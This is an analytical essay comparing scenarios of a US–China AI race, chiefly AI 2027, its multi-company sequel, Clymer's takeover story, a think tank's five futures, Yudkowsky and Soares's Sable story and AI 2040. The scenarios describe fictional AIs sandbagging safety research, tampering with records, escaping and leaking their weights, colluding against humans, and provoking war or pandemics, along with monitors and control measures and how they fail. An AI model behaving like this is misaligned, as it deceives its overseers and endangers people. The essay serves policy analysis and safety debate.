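|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China 12% | – | Six months behind |
| August 2027 | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70% | China 10, OpenBrain 25 | Two months behind |
| September 2027 | – | OpenBrain 50 | Two months behind |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | China 10%, OpenBrain 50% | – | Level |
| February 2028 (slowdown ending) | – | China 150, OpenBrain 200 | Slightly behind |

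With algorithmic progress sped up 25 to 50 times, OpenBrain makes four to eight years of ordinary progress in two months, so officials on both sides take a two-month gap seriously.

In August, both governments make contingency plans. The White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry, to give OpenBrain other American companies' datacentres. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. A few diplomats study a possible arms control treaty, but the administration prefers to extend its lead. In Beijing, doves want to attempt another theft, while hawks want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

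A blockade of Taiwan might be too slow to help China. Harms originally expected that by the autumn of 2027, trouble around Taiwan would delay AI. A commenter in *thoughts on ai 2027* objected that AI companies add only about 10% to their computing power each month, so losing the supply of new chips would take many months to slow them much, and Harms accepted the point. In the scenario, China also approaches American diplomats about a treaty, which would suit it as the losing side, but gets nowhere.

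### Two months of lead, three months of work

By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Its predecessor, Agent-3, monitors it. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise is added to its internal workings, as though it had been doing that research badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, return to Agent-3 and build a weaker system that people can understand. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind.

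In October, a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Alarmed, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, which runs OpenBrain jointly with the company's managers and takes the vote.

By the lead-and-delay calculation, OpenBrain can stop and stay first only if the safety work takes less time than its lead. Nobody on the committee knows how long the work will take. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has a trustworthy model by January that is about as capable as October's Agent-4, so the work takes about three months, a month longer than its two-month lead. With the six-month lead it had in 2026, OpenBrain could have finished the same work with about three months to spare, which makes the theft China's most important action in the plot.

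The six members who vote to continue are therefore right about the arithmetic, given the two-month lead that everyone in the room assumes. But that figure may understate how long OpenBrain could pause. In August, DeepCent was working at about half OpenBrain's pace. If that still holds and OpenBrain pauses, DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress OpenBrain made in two. However, the safety team wants to go further than a pause and replace the current model with a readable one, Safer-1. Its multiplier of 20 is lower than OpenBrain's was in August, so the switch would use up the lead almost at once.

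The calculation also leaves out the value of finishing first. If the committee believes there is a 70% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI and a Chinese victory would be equally catastrophic, then continuing has a 30% chance of going well. Slowing down is the better choice if there is more than a 30% chance that the safety work succeeds and America still finishes first. America could lose the lead for a month or two and still finish first. Losing it for good would help nobody, because DeepCent is no more careful than OpenBrain.

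The main question is therefore whether America could recover. The committee members who want to continue mention only two ways of protecting the lead, sabotage (probably by military attack) and a last-minute treaty, and they consider both extreme. They don't mention taking over the other American companies' compute, although the White House planned for it in August. They also dismiss a joint pause in the same month that China joins European countries, India, Israel and Russia in demanding one. China's demand might be insincere, since a pause would help whoever is behind. But even a one-month Chinese pause would make up the shortfall, and the committee doesn't try to find out whether it could get one.

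### Why Agent-4 is misaligned and why it keeps running

The disaster in *AI 2027* has two causes, and China is responsible for only one of them.

The first is training. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside the few areas where researchers can check the answers, training rewards claims that look honest, whether or not they are. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and to keep AI research moving, and it sees rules the way a chief executive might see irritating regulations. This misalignment develops in stages. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear but isn't plotting. Agent-4 understands that it wants something different from OpenBrain and is willing to scheme for it. Cotra's Alex becomes misaligned in much the same way, in a scenario that doesn't involve China.

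DeepCent's models are more evidence for this. A different company trains them under a different government, and they also end up misaligned. Because both countries' methods produce this fault, an American victory over China would not fix it.

Competition with China gives OpenBrain a reason not to stop. Without China in the story, Agent-4 would be just as dangerous, but OpenBrain's closest competitors would be American companies, which in July are releasing systems close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain would then have a lead of about six months, enough for three months of safety work, and the President could also order those companies to wait. The committee members who want to continue would therefore lose their best argument.

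The two causes overlap. A model whose reasoning people can read is slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 70 for Agent-4, and a company in a close race has good reason to choose the faster one. Competition therefore affects how OpenBrain trains its models as well as whether it stops using them. China is not the only source of that competition, because OpenBrain is also racing its American competitors from the start.

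### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 becomes more cautious. Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain begins using Agent-5 internally in November 2027.

In the same month, China tries to stop the race. DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary realises that much better AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with the evidence of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

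In November, America refuses to stop because China is falling behind, although in September its reason was that China was too close. By the lead-and-delay calculation, this is the best chance anyone gets to stop, because America would keep its lead if both sides paused for three months. Aschenbrenner wanted America to offer China a deal once America was sure of winning, but in AI 2027 China makes the offer and America refuses because it is confident. The humans are not entirely to blame, because by now Agent-5 is choosing the evidence that the committee sees.

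By the end of December 2027, people have probably lost their last chance of keeping control of AI. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises better ones. China's AIs make the same argument to Beijing, and the fear on each side is justified because the AIs really are arming both. China, which in 2027 was a reason to develop AI quickly, has become a reason to give AI an army. Both governments set up special zones with few regulations, where the AIs direct the construction of factories, and by the end of the year the AIs are producing a million robots a month.

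DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ somewhat, but the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029, the two governments reach an apparent peace. On the AIs' advice, each country replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system whose goal is supposed to be for both nations to flourish. International monitors watch both countries replace their chips. The monitors can confirm that the new chips run Consensus-1 but cannot verify its goals, which are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs.

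People then enjoy cures and luxury for some months. In mid-2030, when they are in the way of building more factories, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Both Americans and Chinese die, so the lead that the committee refused to risk in 2027 makes no difference to either.

### The slowdown ending and the fall of the Chinese government

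In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It leaves Agent-4 running at first, but locks the shared memory that half a million copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had learned a good deal about how AI minds work and hidden it, planning to make its successor loyal to itself. They shut it down and build Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, so it can't plot for long undetected.

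In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, with the agreement of the companies' leaders, to close the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, and its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Executives and officials run the enlarged project together under the President. This resembles what Aschenbrenner called the Project, although fear of a misaligned AI contributes as much to it as fear of China. Some of the project's leaders quietly imagine using the AI to seize power. As a safeguard, every committee member can read the others' conversations with the AI.

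By December, America's lead has gone. China now has the more urgent reason to negotiate, because OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute and will probably pull ahead. Beijing wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a complete halt, a joint research project and an international regulator, but reach no agreement. Neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that technical checks would catch the other cheating.

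The authors think the checks could work. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, or devices on the chips could report how they are being used. Each side would assume that the other had hidden some datacentres, but a country with 5% of its previous compute could do research only about 5% as fast, so cheating on that scale would gain it little in the short run. Aschenbrenner had argued that a country that cheated could win outright within months. These figures are a reasonable answer to him, at least if inspectors can find most of the chips. The authors expect a long halt to favour whichever side is better at smuggling and spying.

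In January 2028, OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning people can read. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Oversight Committee was in the same position three months earlier, but it had a lead over China. The Communist Party orders DeepCent to use a safety method that won't slow it down much, and the method fails.

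The American slowdown doesn't last long either. In February, Safer-3 offers the President three strategies: hold back and let China pass, race for military dominance, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and some safety researchers beg for more time because AIs wrote most of the evidence that it is safe. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Acting on the same argument leads to extinction in the other branch, and does no harm here only because Safer-4 happens to be aligned.

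At a summit in June, the Americans warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can see the weights. The warning is true, but the Chinese suspect a trick, and they have no good reason to believe a competitor that would gain so much if China stopped. The Americans then suggest tests that China could run itself. DeepCent-2 passes them, but it may already control the security of the datacentres where the tests run.

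The next month, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, because it doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own research. The two AIs divide up space, most of it going to Safer-4 and its American allies. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more. They also write a generous public treaty as a decoy. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports everything to the White House. Both countries then start replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty, at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out.

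Pro-democracy protests spread through China around 2030, and the Communist Party's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, then elections. Similar events follow in other countries, and a world government forms under the United Nations name, with the United States in control.

The Chinese people get a vote, and most people everywhere become far richer. But for the Chinese government, this is the outcome the General Secretary feared in the race ending, and it comes through a treaty the White House knew was false. Any official in Beijing who found the ending plausible would have a strong reason never to sign an agreement that an American AI had helped design. China doesn't get a trustworthy AI in either ending. The endings differ because the American AI is aligned in only one of them, which America achieves by slowing down for about three months.

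### Is only the disaster realistic?

In his review, Harms says he thinks well of the scenario as a whole but doesn't take the slowdown path very seriously. His first reason is that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. It would therefore escape from its datacentres beforehand and prepare to retaliate if anyone tried to stop it. Countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might be glad to host it.

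A reply in *thoughts on ai 2027* argues that escaping would be more dangerous for Agent-4 than staying. OpenBrain would punish an escape attempt much more harshly than some dishonest research. An escaped Agent-4 would also have far less compute than its competitors, and if another AI took over the world, it might destroy the escaped copies. This argument is persuasive while Agent-4 expects people to keep trusting it, but less so once people have caught it and its survival depends on a 6–4 vote. *AI 2027* itself calls escape possible. If Agent-4 did escape, the committee's vote would matter much less, and the race ending would need to change too.

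Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would worry enough about misalignment. He thinks leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight when they need a different kind of mind. He admits he isn't firm on this, since advisers with an engineering background might persuade them. The committee in the story doesn't have to understand the problem very well to slow down. It does so partly out of fear and partly because the public is furious.

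Harms's objection about coordination is harder to answer. He expects a country that stops and goes back to an older model to lose its place. If both countries paused, he thinks people who wanted to go faster would take models elsewhere and start again, so only a worldwide halt would be likely to work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does lose its lead, as he expects, but it recovers because it has five times DeepCent's compute and because American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project, by about 25% at first and 40% later. If the five other companies had fought the merger in court, or China's defences had held, Harms would probably have been right. The recovery is possible, but it needs several things to go well within about ten weeks.

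The slowdown may also fail for a technical reason. OpenBrain's researchers reach Safer-2 by training many models, reading their thoughts and rejecting the ones that look bad. Harms warns that selecting AIs for seeming safe is risky, because after enough rounds the researchers may have chosen a model whose thoughts look good to them but which isn't aligned. If so, three months is far too short, and the calculation that OpenBrain has time for the slowdown no longer holds. AI 2027 concedes that this ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", so it largely agrees with Harms on this point.

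*My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the other ending is unrealistic because extinction by biological weapons is much less certain than the scenario suggests. By 2029 people in the scenario have cured cancer and perhaps ageing, so they should also have strong defences against disease. This is a fair criticism of a plot in which only the attacker seems to benefit from new technology. But the defenders would need AIs that were on their side, and by 2030 Consensus-1 runs everything in both countries. The objection is strongest against the earlier merger that leaves Consensus-1 without a rival, because if the American and Chinese AIs had stayed separate, either might have warned people about the other.

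Another reply, *LessDoom*, broadly accepts the timeline but criticises the choice of two endings, despite their disclaimers. In those disclaimers, *AI 2027* declines to endorse many of the choices made in either branch, though it says slowing down is better than racing. It describes the hopeful ending as a best guess at how people might muddle through with luck, hard work on alignment and decent people winning power struggles, and not as a plan anyone should aim for.

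The disclaimers partly answer Harms's objection. AI 2027 never claimed that its endings were equally likely. It presents the race ending as a forecast of what seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending as a forecast of how humans would most likely stay in control from the same starting point, assuming that they do. But the two buttons for choosing an ending and the matching 6–4 votes make the endings look equally likely.

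 A reader who sees only the two votes could easily miss it.

In the disclaimers, the authors didn't explain what they would do instead, but they promised policy recommendations in later work and said these would be quite different from either branch. They said Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and invited the companies to describe their own path in a ten-page scenario. They also invited anyone else who disagreed to write one, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

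## Scenarios with several companies, other conflicts or no rival state

In AI 2027, China's theft of one model leaves OpenBrain too little time to replace a later one safely. Four other texts from 2025 and 2026 change who the rivals are. One has three American companies a month apart, and in another an AI provokes a war between the United States and China. Only some of the five scenarios in a European think tank's set depend on rivalry between states. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), one company's AI is enough to kill everybody. These stories can't show what would happen, but they do show what their authors thought a disaster needed.

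### Whether two players are too few

In a response to AI 2027 on the forum LessWrong, Gatlen asked why Anthropic and Google DeepMind are missing from a story in which a Chinese company, DeepCent, is a close competitor. Scott Alexander had defended the choice of a single leading American company. He wrote that most industries have a leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that an intelligence explosion would turn a few months' lead into a large gap in ability. Gatlen answered that, by the same reasoning, DeepCent should have fallen far behind too.

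The theft and China's pooling of its AI industry explain part of this, but OpenBrain's American competitors have legal ways to catch up. They can study the models OpenBrain releases, read any papers it publishes and hire its staff. Gatlen adds that top researchers are scarce and take time to settle in, so a company can't quickly turn extra money into a bigger lead.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President closes the AI projects of five American companies. Gatlen doubts that a president would do this to Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, because they have enough influence to stop the government from favouring one competitor or merging them all. If Gatlen is right, making OpenBrain slow down might just let another American company overtake it. Gatlen isn't sure how much this would change the ending.

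### Three American companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project followed its *AI 2027* (2025) with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a version with more companies. In it, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind it at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind.

By the lead-and-delay calculation, OpenBrain loses first place to another American company if it pauses for more than a month. If all three American companies paused together, they would have about six months before DeepCent caught up. At the start of the story, then, rivalry among the American companies prevents a pause, and China hardly matters. That changes within a few months, when China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 and uses it to build its own model, Deep-1.

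Competition at home affects how the companies build their models. OpenBrain lets its next model reason in a form that people can't read, because this is more efficient, and NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris tries the method, finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and goes back to readable text. It then falls behind, although it has more compute. By August it has adopted unreadable reasoning again, with better tools for inspecting it.

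The companies also hurry their products to market. Some executives want more time to fix faults, but others prevail by arguing that the first company to sell will attract the money for more datacentres. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses its drugs. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four intensive-care patients die.

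After the deaths, the government acts much earlier than in AI 2027. Congress requires the companies to hand over their model weights for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into how to understand and control AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%. The scenario's main author thinks that early releases probably reduce the danger overall, because people see what AI can do before the most dangerous systems exist. A reader replied that four deaths would be in the news for only a day, and that it would take about 10,000 to cause such a reaction. If the reader is right, a race between companies would still rush AI development, but the early releases would not alert people to the danger in time.

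OpenBrain's Agent-4 is dangerously misaligned by September and expects the company to find out. It could copy itself to outside computers, but it would have little compute there and no allies, so it weakens OpenBrain's security and lets Chinese hackers steal the model. DeepCent's Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs secretly work together inside DeepCent to produce a much stronger model, Deep-2.

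In Washington, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but he has Agent-4 shut down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. The same decision splits the committee 6–4 in AI 2027. It is easier here because the competition that made it hard for OpenBrain to slow down in the spring also gives the country another company's model to fall back on in October. That model turns out to be trustworthy.

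The government also ends the rivalry between the companies fairly easily. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge by agreement, and NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the new company. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. OpenBrain doesn't sue, and no senator defends it. The scenario therefore addresses Gatlen's point about the number of companies but not the one about their political influence.

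Ending the rivalry between the two countries takes a treaty, because no president can merge OpenBrain with DeepCent. The treaty shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute for some months. Workers cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a model on them, and inspectors from several countries watch the datacentres. The governments accept this only after Iran attacks an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and after Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further American progress.

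By then China is only one of many countries at odds with the United States. Agent-4 has published its own weights and offered to help the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States responds by offering to share 15% of its AI compute among countries that let Americans inspect their datacentres. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start using Agent-4. Many of them later let it aim their drones and missiles.

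Agent-4 and Deep-2 still give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over the world, mostly by setting people against each other. They settle for a secret deal that gives Deep-2 half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 and its American allies the rest. Humanity survives, and the United States leads a world government, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

Without China, Agent-4 would still be misaligned, because OpenBrain made it that way while racing American companies. But it would have lacked its main ally, most of its compute and its influence over a large army. America would then probably have overtaken it before it had much to bargain with. China matters in the scenario mainly because it gives an escaped AI somewhere to go, and other countries that resent the United States can partly serve the same purpose.

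Besides the extra companies, the scenario has an Agent-4 that fights back, somewhat easier alignment, a more competent government and more persuasive AIs. Any of these could explain humanity's survival, so it can't be credited to the extra companies. The scenario's main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He gave little weight to the extra pressure of a closer race, because OpenBrain already devotes only 3% of its compute to alignment in AI 2027. Having more companies raises both the chance that at least one model is aligned and the chance that at least one isn't.

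Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. He also conceded that Agent-4 gives up too easily in AI 2027, much as Harms had argued.

### An AI that arranges a war

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes his "worst nightmare" in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), though he says he doesn't expect AI to progress so fast or be so hard to control. In the story, a fictional company called OpenEye has trained a model called U3. Two American competitors are four months behind and a Chinese one is seven months behind, so OpenEye feels it has little time to stop and assess its situation. U3 thinks in a form that people can't read. Its values drift during training, and it learns to hide them.

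In March 2026, U3 plants malware throughout OpenEye's computers. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to remove it, a delay the company is unlikely to accept with its competitors so close. Clymer doesn't say which competitors matter more, but his figures suggest the American ones do. If the gaps are still the same, OpenEye would finish the clean-up almost two months behind the American companies and about a month ahead of the Chinese one. The American competitors alone are enough to make the delay unacceptable, and Washington could order those companies to wait.

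Washington doesn't do so, partly because nobody believes the people and AIs who raise the alarm. Claudius, a competitor's AI, correctly accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials ignore the accusation because they think America must beat China, and because companies that are behind have an incentive to call the leader reckless. The American and Chinese governments do agree not to deploy AI far more capable than what OpenEye already sells, except for military uses and some small-scale research. The agreement wouldn't have stopped U3, which had already taken over OpenEye's datacentres. U3 had also slipped a copy of itself to an informant for Israeli intelligence, and within months Israel, Russia and China are running it.

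U3 then exploits the tension between the United States and China. It plans to destroy society with engineered diseases and rebuild industry faster than anyone else, but surviving armies could bomb its factories, so it wants them to use up their weapons on each other first. U3 sends an aide in Beijing a false request for a memo about invading Taiwan, and a CIA informant takes the memo. U3 plants more clues, and after several weeks the CIA is sure that an invasion is coming. Meanwhile, U3 convinces Chinese leaders that America plans to attack their AI supply chains, which fits the American military build-up they can see. Finally, it calls an American warship, using a commander's voice and valid codes, and orders a strike on a Chinese base.

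China sinks the ship. The President is as surprised as anyone, but he decides that war was coming anyway and gets Congress to authorise it. Within two weeks, both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war, but officials on both sides are suspicious about how the fighting began. U3 still releases its diseases. The two countries quickly make an emergency treaty and later fire nuclear missiles at Russia, which has surrendered to U3. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive.

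In Clymer's text, U3 "expects to prevail" without the war and starts it to improve its odds. The war seems to help, since the armies that later attack U3's bases have few missiles left. But before China does anything, U3 is already misaligned, controls OpenEye's datacentres and is working on biology. In a peaceful world, U3 would still attempt to cause this disaster but would be somewhat less likely to succeed.

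The war is also among the least reliable parts of the story. Just before describing the attack on humanity, Clymer says that he is 22, has not studied biology seriously since high school, and is probably "wildly off" about what a superintelligence would do. His account of how competitors discourage a company from stopping doesn't depend on his knowledge of biology or his guesses about a superintelligence.

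### Five futures written from Europe

The scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, have two endings each and are meant to help policymakers test their plans. The think tank started from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations of answers. One question was whether the American and Chinese governments both launch huge projects to outpace each other. The think tank discarded every combination in which they do so without AI that can speed up AI research, because it thought AI would not otherwise become a high enough national security priority.

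Two of the five scenarios have no such race. In "Plateau", AI stops improving quickly, and defence analysts in America and China decide that it won't give either side a decisive advantage. In the worse ending, an American company publishes a powerful model's weights, outsiders remove the safeguards, and criminals use the model for a wave of cyberattacks.

In "Big AI", five American companies dominate, and China is more than a year behind by early 2027. In the worse ending, the serious conflict is between America and Europe. The US government bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large open models, even abroad, and the EU retaliates with fines and surprise audits. American companies then begin to suspend their services across the EU, which has few alternatives, and this causes an economic disaster in Europe.

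"Diplomacy" includes rivalry between states, but the rivalry does not cause the dangerous event. An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its company because a user keeps asking it for quick profits, and it steals about $140,000 through scams before the authorities shut it down. The rivalry limits what governments do next. In 2029, the most cautious American company asks Washington and Beijing to ban models above a certain level of ability, including those used only inside companies. Neither president will stop research at home, so they ban only the release of such models. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI and dozens of countries sign a treaty. In the other, the American President approves a twelve-month trial of a new research AI in 2031, and Beijing follows within days.

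"Arms race" depends on state rivalry throughout. The American government brings its three leading companies into a project that only about 200 people know about, and China merges its own companies into a national effort. As in AI 2027, China waits for a better American model to steal, then takes it with an insider's help. In 2028, China proposes a pause in military AI and links the proposal to its plans for Taiwan. The United States refuses because neither side could verify the pause. One ending is a war over Taiwan in which automated systems retaliate within seconds. In the other, a blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and then a shaky truce, with outside auditors in the datacentres and Europe as a third power. The disaster is a war between governments, and no AI turns against people in either ending.

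"Take-off" is closest to AI 2027. Each government backs its leading company, and nobody will accept a delay that might give the other side a six-month lead, so safety testing is minimal. Unlike in AI 2027, China doesn't steal anything. Its leading company, UnboundAI, publishes powerful models to keep American companies from dominating the world, and terrorists use one of them to design a virus. In the worse ending, AIs with different hidden goals kill dozens of leaders with small drones and then build a joint successor. By 2196, about 220 million people remain, well fed and confined to safe zones. The better ending follows the same race up to 2030, but the companies are luckier with alignment, and most of the AIs continue to act in people's interests.

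Two of the five scenarios depend on rivalry between states, a third depends on it partly, and the other two do not. The authors chose the scenarios for their variety and usefulness to policymakers, so this split is not an estimate of how likely each kind of future is.

### A story in which one company is enough

In the middle part of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe an invented company, Galvanic, whose AI, Sable, also thinks in a form people can't read. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on a huge number of chips to work on unsolved mathematical problems. Sable has developed aims that its makers never intended, and it realises that Galvanic would try to stop it from pursuing them. It hides these aims, copies its weights to outside computers and raises money. Later it spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer, and people give it more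 and more compute because they need its help to find treatments. Everybody dies once Sable's machines can operate without people.

The plot does not depend on China. The authors argue that current methods produce AIs whose goals nobody can choose, so a superintelligence built with them would kill everyone, whichever company or country made it. On that view, a longer lead would not help, and winning the race would be as bad as losing it. In AI 2027, a Chinese theft can decide the outcome only because the safety work takes months rather than decades. How much the rivalry matters therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which these authors disagree about.

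It also depends on whether people notice the danger. Galvanic never has to choose between safety and its place in the race, because it doesn't know that anything is wrong. OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 in both stories about it. Until then, nobody has to ask who would overtake OpenBrain if it stopped. A critic of the book could reasonably object that Sable gets everything right the first time, while a real AI would make mistakes that people could see.

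Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, which governments would enforce by destroying datacentres if necessary. If any developer anywhere could cause the catastrophe, a halt that left out either the United States or China would fail.

| Text | Actors | What prevents a pause | Are weights stolen? | Government's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
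| AI Futures Project | Three US companies, DeepCent, then many governments | Competitors a month behind, then fear of China, until the treaty | Yes, twice by China, the second time with the AI's help | Tests models, shuts one down, merges companies, signs a treaty | Humanity survives but loses three-quarters of space |
| Clymer | OpenEye, two US competitors and a Chinese one | Close competitors, and officials set on beating China | Yes, by Israeli intelligence, with the AI's help | Guards the leading company, then fights a war the AI provoked | 3% of people survive, under the AI's rule |
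| Centre for Future Generations | US and Chinese states and companies, with the EU | Distrust and lack of verification in "Arms race", fear of delay in "Take-off" | By China in "Arms race"; Nova copies itself in "Diplomacy" | From light regulation to secret national projects | Ten endings, from prosperity to war and loss of control |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Galvanic and its AI | Nobody notices the danger in time | The AI copies itself | Minor | Everyone dies |

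## AI 2040: the rival becomes a treaty partner

On 9 July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down together. The slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The full title adds "Plan A" because the group is recommending this future, not predicting it. The subtitle, quoted in Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, is "The least bad plan we currently know of." According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors are Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, who all worked on *AI 2027*, along with Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead.

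Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing to AI 2040 but chose not to be an author this time. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while everyone else behaves as they probably would in real life, including trying to thwart America when that benefits them. China therefore needs its own reasons to sign a treaty. The new scenario's main task is to present a believable deal between governments, since in AI 2027 the human negotiators never reach a treaty and the AIs arrange a sham one.

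### From a halt in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In AI 2040, AI is heading for an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s, and several alarming episodes convince the US government that it has no control over what happens next. Its analysts repeat Aschenbrenner's warning that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. The President proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China agrees in 2029.

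AI 2040 explains with particular care why Beijing would agree to a treaty. Chinese leaders share many American worries, including social disruption and the risk of extinction. They are also losing the race, because America has better models and enough extra compute to increase its lead. A treaty that enforces a tie therefore gives China more than it could expect from racing.

The deal begins by halting all large-scale AI research for about six months. A halt is the easiest rule to check, because each side only has to declare its chips and admit inspectors, without revealing its algorithms. Meanwhile the two governments build the monitoring they need before research can resume.

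In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better models in datacentres that both governments monitor. The governments set a ceiling on how capable the models can be and raise it together. Other countries accept the rules in exchange for access to the models, datacentres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

By the mid-2030s, AI matches the best human experts, and the governments stop raising the limit on its capabilities. Safety now rests mainly on *control*, which means preventing AIs from doing harm even if they want to. The AIs run in guarded datacentres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and guards search people for USB drives. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, but AI 2040 argues that they could contain these models while the models do an enormous amount of alignment research.

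*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Growth this fast could restart the rivalry. If two equal economies grew at 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times larger after a decade. The governments therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special zones that everyone can monitor.

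Around 2040, when people are very confident that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over the most dangerous decisions. The American President and the Chinese leader still make policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. The intelligence explosion comes soon afterwards. Alexander says the date is there for the sake of the story, and that the AIs could take until 2100 if they needed to.

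America gives up more at the start, because it is ahead. It lets Chinese auditors into its datacentres, makes its companies publish most of their methods, and gives up its chance of outright victory. China gives up secret development and lets American auditors into its datacentres and chip factories. By the end, both governments have given up sole command of their nuclear weapons, a far greater concession than inspections.

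### How each side checks the other

Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning each side should benefit even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The checks start with new chips, since few firms can design or make them. Nvidia and Huawei are among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC run the main factories. The two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries watch the deliveries.

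Existing chips are harder to control. Most are in datacentres the size of small cities, which are difficult to hide, and investigators can trace many others through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that investigators would find 98.5% of existing chips. The owners then move these chips to licensed sites that the other country can inspect.

A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, separates datacentres that run finished models from research datacentres, which produce new ones. The first kind serves chatbots, robots and office software. Only approved models can run there, and a computer that the inspecting side trusts can rerun some of the work to check that the answers match. Research datacentres are much more dangerous, because someone could use one to start an intelligence explosion. American and Chinese monitors make sure every company there logs its experiments and training runs.

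Most of those logs are open to the public. Under what AI 2040 calls total research transparency, anyone can read the algorithms and rent chips in a research datacentre to run experiments on the latest models. The weights stay secret. To stop people smuggling them out, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and copies everything that leaves to a public database.

Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades. The limit alone wouldn't make theft that slow, because a ten-terabyte file would take only about four months to transfer at that speed. Theft would take decades if the weights were far larger, or if other users took up nearly all of the connection. The plan auctions the capacity, so a thief would at least have to compete for it.

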